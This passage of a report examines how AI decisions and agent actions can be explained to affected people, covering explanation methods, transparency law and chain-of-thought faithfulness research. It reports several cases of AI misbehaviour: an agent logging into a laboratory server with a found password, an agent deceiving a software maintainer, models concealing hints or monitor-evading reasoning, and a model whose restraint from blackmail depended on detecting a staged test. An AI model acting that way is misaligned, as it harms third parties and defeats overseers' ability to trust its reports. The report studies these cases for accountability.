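The lender can replace the missing rule with a post-hoc explanation from a method such as LIME. Creel describes applying LIME to a program that diagnoses illnesses by weighing hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. LIME gives the doctor a short list, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue for a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as functional transparency about that one decision, although the program itself never used such a list. Such lists may not be accurate enough to rely on, but that is a separate problem.

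Counterfactual explanations are easier to give, because the lender can change an input and run the network again without understanding how it works. If the network has 300 inputs and the lender tries one alternative value for each, it needs 300 runs to test each change alone and 44,850 to test every pair, which a computer can do easily. But many of these changes might reverse the refusal, including some that are useless to the applicant, such as having bought her groceries on a different day. Someone has to pick out the changes she could make or the entries she might dispute.

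Creel analyzes what skilled people can know about a system, setting aside secrecy and the public's lack of training. Her three levels therefore set an upper limit on what the lender could truthfully tell the applicant, who may actually learn much less.

### Agents that take hundreds of steps

The agent that entered the laboratory's server presents a different problem. In Creel's terms, the company may have quite good run transparency, because the log shows every command, when the agent gave it, and what came back. A neural network produced each command, but the log is much easier to read than the network. An administrator would understand the lines that show the agent finding the password, logging in and copying the file.

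The company first has to find those lines. Creel points out that even when each step of a program is clear, checking all of them can take longer than a human lifetime. At one minute per step, someone could read a 400-step log in less than seven hours, but a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would need over 8,000 people reading eight hours a day. In practice it has to search the logs with software and decide what to search for. Logins, messages to strangers, payments and deletions would be sensible choices because they often affect someone outside the company.

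There is also no rule to report, because the company told the agent to collect results and probably told it nothing about stray passwords. The account can instead include what the agent was allowed to do, which tools it had, and who decided both.

Counterfactuals also become less certain. The lender's formula always gives the same score for the same facts, but language models usually generate text partly at random, and the websites an agent visits change. The company could build a copy of the server and repeat the task from the step before the login. Suppose the agent uses the password in 70 of 100 runs, but in only 4 of 100 when it is instructed to use only passwords the company has given it. The company could then say that the instruction would probably have prevented the break-in.

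This counterfactual changes something about the company, not the affected person as in the lender's case, which is appropriate because the administrator wants to know what the company should have done differently. The company may prefer to tell her that nothing would have happened if her colleague hadn't left the password in a public repository. That is also true, and she should change the password, but it leaves out what the company could have done.

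### A standard with levels for each audience

IEEE standard 7001, from an international association of engineers, is an attempt to specify what information different audiences should receive. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft, which they helped to write, in *IEEE P7001*. The draft defines transparency as passing on honest information that is relevant to the causes of what a system did, in a form meaningful to the recipient. It divides recipients into five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

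For each group, the draft has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each defined level requires a particular feature, so an assessor only has to check whether the feature is there. For a robot's users, for example, level 1 requires only a user manual. Level 3 requires a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" by displaying or speaking an explanation of the robot's last action. Level 4 requires the robot to answer counterfactual questions about its own behaviour, such as what it would do if its owner fell over.

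Accident investigators need a log. At level 2 of the standard, the log must record the robot's sensor readings, the users' commands and the robot's movements, with dates and times. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. The standard has separate levels for users, and in 2021 most robots could not meet levels 3 and 4 of these. A language model can now easily produce an answer to "why did you just do that?", but it may not be the honest answer that the standard's definition requires.

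The standard is unusual in including bystanders, who count as third parties in this report. At level 1, people should be unlikely to mistake the system for anything else, and it should identify itself whenever it begins an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it records. Winfield and colleagues apply this to an imaginary robot that vacuums hospital corridors. Its lights and sounds show what it is doing, and visible cues show where its sensors are. The manufacturer also publishes what data the robot stores and why. A hospital visitor can therefore avoid the robot and find out whether it has filmed her.

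If the robot trips her, though, the detailed information goes to investigators and lawyers, and she depends on them to pass it on. The bystander levels provide a warning before any harm, but no account of it afterwards. Such a warning could still help third parties affected by AI agents. If every agent had to identify itself when it connected to a server, the laboratory's own records would have shown the administrator that an AI agent had logged in.

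A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a robot with a manual but no information for bystanders would qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want its level stated for each group. The appropriate levels depend on the harm the system could do, and the draft leaves them to a separate risk assessment.

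### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a legal right to some parts of an account. Article 22 prohibits decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view, and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

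Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, part of its non-binding introduction. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), ruling that the right exists. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although its actual assessment had found her not creditworthy.

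The Court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The firm cannot do this by sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and it cannot refuse because the calculation is complicated. A lender that chooses a neural network therefore still has to explain its decisions. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan example, the lender might therefore satisfy Article 15(1)(h) with the sentence about two missed payments or €47,500. The applicant can get the list of facts under a different part of Article 15, the right of access to her own data.

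An expert consulted by the Austrian court said CK needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the firm had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her. Such information can contain trade secrets and other people's data. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a firm that objects to sharing it on these grounds must give it to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

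This arrangement makes it easier to give an account that is both true and usable. The customer can receive two plain sentences, and a judge can check the formula behind them. But the customer may have to go to court first. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that decision over a €10 contract.

Article 22 doesn't apply when a human really makes the decision, even with advice from a program. The Court narrowed this gap in an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules just by buying the score and having an employee approve the result.

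Some laws go further for particular groups. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 covers administrative decisions even when an algorithm only assisted. On request, the public body must disclose how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and how it weighted them in that person's case. A French agency that lent money by the formula above would have to reveal the 2 and the 15. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires explanations for people who work through apps. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems. A small seller can therefore learn the general criteria, but not why her own products moved to the ninth page.

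### Notices of refused credit in the United States

US law entitles refused borrowers to reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as credit card balances that are too high compared with her limits.

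Our applicant's notice might list "income too low" and "missed payments". The official commentary to Regulation B allows lenders to choose the reasons by comparing her with all applicants or with those who only just qualified, so the order of the reasons could depend on which comparison the lender uses, as it did in the calculation above. The lender need not tell her the score she would have needed, how many payments it thinks she missed, or what would have changed the outcome. She can find the false entry through a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the lender used a credit report, it must name the credit bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors.

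This system is less ambitious than the European one, but it has the practical advantage that applicants get a notice even if they don't suspect a program was involved. It leaves out anyone who never applied for credit, such as a woman who never sees a job advertisement or a builder who loses work because his customer couldn't borrow.

### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content, disclosure of deepfakes, and notice to people subjected to emotion recognition. These are all duties to give notice, and none requires anyone to explain a decision.

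Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask an organisation that uses a high-risk system to explain clearly the system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 includes decisions that an employee makes on the basis of a system's output, which Article 22 of the GDPR mostly doesn't cover. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the list still includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud.

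In July 2026, the EU postponed parts of the Act through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main reasons were that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by Holistic AI, a company that sells compliance services, lists the new dates. The obligations for the high-risk uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 as planned, but generative systems on the market before then have until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

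Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, which postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But it gives rights only against users of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A refused borrower could argue that her right already exists because Annex III lists credit scoring. The lender could answer that no system on that list is legally high-risk before December 2027. Both readings are plausible, and the amended timetable doesn't resolve the disagreement.

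The uncertainty matters most to people whose loan officer relied on a program's advice, because someone refused entirely by a program can already use the GDPR. The duty in Article 26(11), which is also deferred, may matter more in practice. It requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Until it applies, a borrower may not know to ask for an explanation under Article 86.

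### What third parties can demand

Article 50 comes closest to covering third parties, because it can protect people who aren't customers. The software maintainer an agent deceived in AISI's test might have benefited from such a rule, although a developer could argue that a general-purpose agent isn't intended to interact with strangers. The laboratory's administrator is in a weaker position because the agent never spoke to her, so it had no conversation in which to identify itself.

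The other provisions don't help her either, because nobody profiled or evaluated her and she did not apply for anything. If the copied file contained data about patients in an experiment, the company might have to inform them under Article 14 of the GDPR, because it obtained their data from someone else. Under the GDPR's data breach rules, even the laboratory, as the holder of the data, might have to report the break-in to a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. These provisions would not entitle the administrator whose server the company entered to hear from it.

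These laws apply when a decision is about a person or her data is involved. A duty to the administrator would instead have to arise from the damage, like a driver's duty to the owner of a parked car he has scraped.

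## Whether the account is true

An account can have all six parts of the lender's letter and still be false. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a misleading score, and she could not have found that out by reading it more carefully. P2 requires the account to be true as well as usable, but the person who receives it usually has little means of checking whether it is true.

A false account can come from the operator, from the method that computes a post-hoc explanation, or from the system itself. A bank may tell an applicant that its program ignores postcodes when it uses them. A post-hoc method such as SHAP or LIME may misdescribe the model. A language model that writes its own refusals may give reasons that did not influence the decision to refuse. Someone at the bank can check the claim about postcodes against the list of inputs. But the bank may pass on a false explanation from SHAP or the language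 model without anyone there realising it is false.

### What simplification leaves out

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) pointed out early on that a complex system may weigh a million features, while people can take in only the few most important. It concluded that any human-friendly explanation of such a system has to be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie", and compared it to telling a small child that babies come from a store.

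That comparison is too pessimistic. The child learns nothing true, whereas an applicant who hears that she was refused a loan because of three missed payments learns something true, even if the letter omits how the code treats a payment that arrives at midnight. It matters more whether the omitted parts would change her conclusions. Suppose a network estimates her chance of repaying at 0.20 below the average, with the four largest factors accounting for 0.04 and 996 small ones for the other 0.16. A letter that lists the four is accurate about each of them, but most of the shortfall would remain even if she fixed all four.

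An explanation can also name the right factors but misrepresent how they combine. Suppose the network subtracts 30 points from applicants who have an unpaid debt and have also moved house in the past year, but subtracts nothing for either fact alone. If the baseline is someone with neither, SHAP's rule divides the 30 points equally, so it would report −15 for each. The applicant would naturally conclude that repaying the debt would gain her 15 points, when it would actually gain her all 30.

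*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another in guiding the decision. This definition allows for simplification, so an explanation need not report every computation. By this standard, the letter with four factors fails because it leaves out most of what mattered, and the two scores of −15 fail because they don't show the connection.

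They break faithfulness down into four requirements. The stated steps must be causally relevant, so that changing them would change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on those steps, and the explanation must include every critical cause. The reasoning must also be sound, meaning it follows correct standards of logic or law. They are inconsistent about this last requirement, saying it is not strict but also counting it among the jointly necessary conditions. It would be better to drop it. If a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her ethnicity, the explanation she most needs is a faithful report of bad reasoning.

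### The hint test

It is especially easy to mistake a plausible chain of thought for a faithful one, because it reads like the reasoning itself. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% relied on them as accounts of what a model had computed. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

Since a large model's internal numbers are hard to interpret directly, researchers mostly look for inconsistencies in its behaviour. For example, a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, giving a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists this kind of contradiction among the signs of unfaithful reasoning, and finds that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, though not entirely.

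The most common test uses hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, carried it out as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Keep the case only if the model now answers D. If it still answers B, the hint did not change the answer and the model has nothing to acknowledge.
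4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cases, among those where a hint changed the model's answer, in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. If a hint changes the answer to 30 questions out of 100, and the chain of thought acknowledges this for 12 of them, the rate is 40%. The rate does not measure what share of all the model's explanations are true, because it covers only cases in which a planted hint changed the answer.

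Some answers change by chance. If a model switched its answer at random on nine questions with four options each, it would choose the hinted option about three times, and a faithful chain of thought would not mention the hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a more careful version of the test. It uses open-ended questions, where a chance match is less likely, and includes only those the model answers correctly without the hint, so that its ordinary errors don't count as effects of the hint.

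### What the tests have found

The test comes from Miles Turpin and colleagues, who published their results in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and instead argued in detail for the wrong answers.

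In 2025, Anthropic's "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" applied the test to two models that write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young, the study placed six kinds of hint in questions from two collections of exam-style problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct results raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. Models trained to exploit hints for rewards mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were also longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not a reliable sign of honesty. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports some later cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

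Young repeated the experiment on 498 questions with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 10,276 runs, a text hint changed the model's answer to the one the hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was not consistently higher for larger ones.

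These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but partly because Young measured something slightly different. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the model itself may have changed. He also scored every case a second time, with a keyword search followed by a panel of three other models for the unclear cases. The two methods often disagreed:

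| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| You gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

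Much of the disagreement comes from different counting rules, as the professor example shows. A keyword search counts any sentence about what the professor believes, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning presented the answer as *depending* on the professor. A model can mention his opinion, say it will solve the problem independently, and then arrive at his answer anyway. Whether that counts as an acknowledgment depends partly on the definition, so a single faithfulness figure for a model means little without the counting rule.

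Most affected parties would never see a chain of thought, only the final answer, so a different comparison in the same study matters more to them. Using keywords alone, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young infers that the models suppress the information, but they may just write short answers, since the instructions asked them to select an option and not to explain themselves. Either way, a refused applicant doesn't see the sentence that would help her, because it is in the chain of thought, which the bank has and she doesn't.

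The models in Young's study were current in early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that chain-of-thought monitorability, roughly how much a reader can learn about misbehaviour from the chain of thought, had decreased in its flagship model GPT-6 Astra.

### How much a chain of thought can still show

A chain of thought that omits the hint may still be partly informative, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can even be faithful. Suppose a hint leads a model to examine option D first, and the model then finds a real argument for D that it would otherwise have missed. The chain of thought would leave out why the model started with D, but the argument it reports would still have helped produce the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. They add that a high score is weaker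 evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because a model that always mentions planted hints may still leave out other influences.

Some researchers test a model's stated reasoning by deleting or rewriting a step and checking whether the answer changes. If a model explains that √144 is 12 because 12 × 12 = 144, and still answers 12 after researchers delete that step, the step probably wasn't needed. But a model may behave oddly when continuing from text it would never have written, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the step mattered.

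Stated reasoning is probably most useful for long and difficult tasks. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, but it may be unable to plan forty steps without notes. In such tasks the text is part of how the model reaches its result. If the agent that entered the laboratory's server wrote down that it had found a password, its later steps would depend on that note. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have read models' chains of thought and caught the models cheating on tasks.

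The same research found that training can make this evidence unreliable. When developers based part of the reward on monitoring the chain of thought, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving. A law that judged explanations by how reasonable they sound could push operators in the same direction. A bank whose model writes "this applicant lives in the wrong area" could change how the model decides, but it could more easily train the model not to write such sentences.

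### Records that the system does not write

A more reliable approach is to record what a system does separately from what it says. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. Investigators could use these records to find out how and why a robot caused an accident. By 2022, Winfield and Jirotka had built and tested model versions for two small robots, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The draft standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), describes a device or software module that securely records sensor data, movements and control decisions.

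Charisi and colleagues imagined a robot with an "ethical governor", a component that checks planned actions against ethical rules. They argued that if such a recorder logged the robot's internal states, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. This is plausible if the governor applies readable rules, because the record would show, for example, that it rejected a route under a rule against damaging property. A language model has no such component. A complete record of its internal states would be an enormous collection of numbers, which the investigator would still have to find a way to interpret.

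For an AI agent, a recorder mostly helps to establish *what* happened. An agent might report that it downloaded all the results from public pages when the log shows that it logged in to a private server. The report is then false about the agent's actions, and nobody has to settle whether it was faithful to the model's reasoning. This works only if the software that runs the commands writes the log and the agent cannot change it.

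The company could also alter the log before showing it to anyone. An easy safeguard is to compute a short code from each day's log and deposit it with an outside body. Any later change to the log would almost certainly produce a different code, so the outside body would notice. This can't reveal events the company never recorded, and a company that fears liability has some reason to record less.

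### Looking inside the model

Researchers who study internal representations try to answer the "why" question without relying on the model's own text. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculate how small changes in those numbers would affect the words the model produces, now or later. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts to find what a pattern of numbers generally disposes the model to say. Applying the average to the model's state on a new text gives a ranked list of words.

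The list can include words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the list partway through the processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how the researchers tested whether this pattern affected the answer. They replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", and Claude answered 6. This is better evidence than a chain of thought can provide by itself, because the researchers changed a supposed cause and the result changed with it.

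The method has also revealed influences that a model's text does not disclose. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found out that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never resorted to blackmail, but the list contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour apparently depended in part on recognising that the situation was staged.

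A tool like this could help establish how far the agent that deceived a software maintainer during AISI's test recognised that he was real, which remains uncertain. Suppose an investigator applied the lens to the moment when the agent wrote to him and found the word "fake". The word might mean that the model treated the maintainer as part of a simulation, or it might equally refer to the false identities that the agent had invented. If an agent's conduct can be excused at all, only the first reading would partly excuse it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens yields a loose collection of concepts and does not show how the model connects them.

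Gurnee and colleagues also note that the basic method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word, and that some of the lists it produces make no sense. Routine processing can also bypass the patterns the method detects. When the researchers replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. If a lending model associates certain surnames with default just as automatically, the method may not show it. The researchers think the method would be useful for monitoring but do not claim that it is sufficient.

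Anthropic developed the method and tested it mainly on its own models, whose internal states outsiders cannot inspect. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which makes the general approach more credible. But the replication doesn't let anyone outside Anthropic check what the lens found in a particular Claude model.

### Comparing models with people

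People's reports of their own reasons are unreliable too. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that human introspection is largely restricted to slow, step-by-step thinking, and that we often invent interpretations of our own mental processes. One of their examples is choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps the photograph someone chose for the one they rejected. The person often doesn't notice the swap and gives reasons for preferring the photograph they rejected.

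Language models can also explain their answers in ways that don't match how they reached them. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That method works, but an analysis of the model's internal processing showed that it had reached its correct answer differently, relying partly on something more like a memorised table of approximate sums.

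Whether or not machines should meet a higher standard than people, a fair comparison uses the same kind of evidence for both. It compares a model's stated reasons with a loan officer's stated reasons, and the model's log with the officer's file. Stated reasons from either can misrepresent how the decision was made, so a bank should check both rather than reject the model's for that weakness and accept the officer's.

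Barez and colleagues give three reasons for expecting more of models than of people. We can cross-examine people using documents and other direct evidence, people are not normally trained in a way that separates their real thoughts from what they say, and we may inspect a model's internals in ways that would violate a person's rights. The first reason is weak, because a bank could also keep documents about its model's decisions. The second is stronger, although people do learn to give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. The third shows that a higher standard is permissible, and perhaps one day achievable, but the limits of the Jacobian lens suggest that inspection cannot yet establish why a particular model refused a particular loan.

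### What an affected party can check alone

The applicant with three recorded missed payments can compare the facts in the letter with her payslips and bank statements, and redo the lender's sum, but she can't tell from the letter whether the lender used that formula. This is why CK's expert wanted other people's scores. Applicants can do something similar by comparing letters. If the lender tells her that the cut-off is 50, and refuses someone else in the same week with a score of 52, at least one of the letters is false, though neither applicant could have known this from her own letter.

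If a language model refused her, she has much less information with which to check its explanation. To find out whether her name influenced the decision, she would have to submit the same application under a different name, which would be fraud. An auditor with access to the system could run this test legitimately. He might run 1,000 applications twice, changing only the names, and find that 20 decisions change. This is the hint test with the name as the hint. If none of the 20 written refusals mentions the name, the auditor knows that the model's stated reasons left out a factor that changed the decision. He could test her own application the same way.

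Unlike the applicant, the laboratory's administrator controls some of the evidence. Her server may have recorded when the agent logged in, which account it used and which files it copied. If the company's letter mentions one file and her records show three, she can prove the letter wrong herself. But she can't see whether the company has deleted its copy, whether the agent used her server's password elsewhere, or whether new restrictions on the agent are working. She may also have no useful records, since even the Australian government's systems failed to detect the Medicare breach.

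For everything else, affected parties depend on someone with access to the operator's logs, code and staff. Charisi and colleagues recognised early on that a victim's lawyer would need to understand a robot's ethical rules, how it applied them and what its black box recorded, and that manufacturers might treat some of this as a trade secret. A regulator or court can examine this material in confidence, as the Court of Justice of the European Union provided for in CK's case. The affected party must then trust the regulator or court instead of the company. That is usually an improvement, but it matters who pays the verifier, who chooses the cases and whether the methods are public.

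A verifier can also promise only what the methods allow. He can establish with some confidence that the agent used a password it found, because the log shows this. If the company adds that the agent did so because it misunderstood its instructions, he can rerun the task with clearer ones and see whether the behaviour stops. If it does, that would support the company's explanation without proving it, since clearer instructions might also stop an agent that had understood the original ones. In an honest report, he would state which parts of the account he had verified and which he had found only plausible.

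Even a good audit of the lender as a whole leaves the applicant with some uncertainty. Suppose an auditor picks 50 of the lender's refusal letters at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds no errors. He can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of the letters are false. If the lender sends 10,000 a year, nearly 600 of them could still be false. An applicant who thinks her letter may be one of these needs someone to check that letter.

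## Whether an account is enough to judge a decision

Suppose someone checks the applicant's letter and finds every statement in it true and complete. The applicant then knows what the lender did and why. To tell whether the lender wronged her, she also needs a standard for judging its reasons, and sometimes facts about other people. So P3, the premise that this knowledge is enough for her to tell, doesn't follow automatically.

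### Whether transparency is a moral principle

Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, describe transparency as a "pro-ethical condition" that can help or hinder ethical principles, rather than as an ethical principle itself. This matters here because, if openness were itself a large part of acting rightly, a full account of a decision would do much to settle whether it was right.

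Turilli and Floridi argue that disclosure matters morally when it affects some other principle. A notice that new email has arrived has no such effect, so it is morally neutral. Accountability, safety and informed consent depend on information. When Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to bursting, for example, drivers' safety depended on hearing about the recall. Privacy and copyright restrict who may have information and what they may do with it, so a hospital supports privacy by telling patients who will see their records. But an organisation can undermine these principles by disclosing false or incomplete information, as Enron did before its collapse, or by disclosing too much. They therefore think that organisations should decide case by case what to disclose.

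Other philosophers consider transparency a principle in its own right. They build on W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that we have several basic duties, such as justice and beneficence, each of which binds us unless a weightier one overrides it. They argue that a duty of transparency follows from these, because sharing knowledge usually benefits people, withholding it can be unjust, and anyone who accepts power over others implicitly promises some openness. Transparency sometimes conflicts with privacy, but it can still be a value, just as liberty is a value even though it can lead to bad results. They would also reject Enron as an example of harmful transparency, because a company that publishes misleading figures isn't transparent if transparency means that people have relevant and understandable information.

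The dispute about Enron is mostly about what "transparency" means. Turilli and Floridi use the word for disclosing information, while their opponents use it for a state of affairs in which people can know something. The two sides differ more seriously about what happens when secrecy is justified. Suppose a police force won't say in which conditions its number-plate cameras fail, because fleeing drivers would take advantage. If transparency is only a condition for other things, the police may owe nobody anything further. If it is a duty, it keeps some force even when a weightier duty overrides it, much as someone who misses lunch with a friend to take a stranger to hospital still owes the friend an apology. The police would then have to explain the secrecy, and perhaps let an independent expert examine the cameras.

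The police probably do owe the public that much, but Turilli and Floridi can reach the same conclusion, since holding the police accountable requires someone to know how well the cameras work. The views differ mainly when no other principle is at stake. If a music service keeps its shuffling method secret, the duty view suggests that listeners have a small complaint, which is hard to believe.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) gives transparency a supporting role. It adapts the assurance case, a structured argument that safety engineers use to show that something like an aircraft is safe enough. The adapted version argues that it is ethically acceptable to use a particular system, such as a fleet of driverless taxis, in a particular place. The argument rests on four principles, which are justice, beneficence,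 non-maleficence and respect for human autonomy. Transparency is added as a "+1" that helps people check the other four. A taxi company could publish everything about its fleet and still fail to show that using it is ethically acceptable, for instance because most of the accidents happen in a district where the taxis never pick anyone up.

Neither side of the dispute gives P3 much support. Someone can act badly even when a condition for acting well, such as transparency, is present, and a company can fulfil a duty of transparency while breaking several other duties. Kant makes the same point about publicity when he remarks that a sufficiently powerful ruler can announce an unjust plan.

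### The judge who tosses a coin

*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) describes a judge who decides whether to grant bail by tossing a coin and freely says so. Her account is true, complete and easy to understand, but she still wrongs the defendant because she has made an arbitrary decision about his liberty.

The example shows that disclosing a decision procedure doesn't make it acceptable. It is a weaker objection to P3 than it first appears, because the defendant can tell that the judge has wronged him as soon as he hears about the coin. Nearly everyone agrees that judges shouldn't decide bail at random. But if a hospital has one bed left for two equally sick patients and a doctor tosses a coin, "We tossed a coin" is a good answer to the patient who loses. The same account leads to opposite verdicts because of moral standards that neither the judge nor the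 doctor has stated.

Grant and colleagues think the judge has failed to show the defendant *due consideration*. A decision-maker shows due consideration when she adopts a procedure that responds appropriately to the moral claims people have on how she decides about them. Some of these claims depend on facts about the person. For example, an innocent defendant has a claim to acquittal, and therefore to safeguards that make a wrongful conviction less likely, such as a competent lawyer. Other claims hold whatever the facts about the person are, so a prosecutor shouldn't use an illegal wiretap even against someone he knows to be guilty.

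The duties of due consideration divide into evidential duties, which apply to finding out what a person is like, and practical duties, which apply to deciding how to treat her once the facts are known.

Accuracy is part of evidential consideration. Grant and colleagues imagine a court that could use an accurate program to estimate the risk of reoffending but instead uses one called TEALEAVES, which scores people at random. Sacco and Vanzetti are falsely accused of murder, and neither is dangerous. The court detains Sacco because TEALEAVES gives him a high score, and releases Vanzetti because his is low. Sacco can complain that the court detained a harmless man. He can also complain that it treated him worse than Vanzetti for no reason, but only if he knows about Vanzetti.

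A program that is accurate on average can still fail a particular person. In another of their examples, a defendant has a long criminal record and a high risk score. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his past behaviour, that surgeons have removed it, and that he is no longer dangerous. The program has no input for this kind of evidence. A judge who simply followed the score would unfairly ignore readily available evidence in the defendant's favour.

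Decision-makers also have to ignore some evidence even when it helps them predict. An employer shouldn't count an applicant's race against her, even if past discrimination has made race correlated with qualifications. Deleting race from the data may not be enough, because a program can often infer it from other features. Similarly, Amazon's recruitment software learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's soccer".

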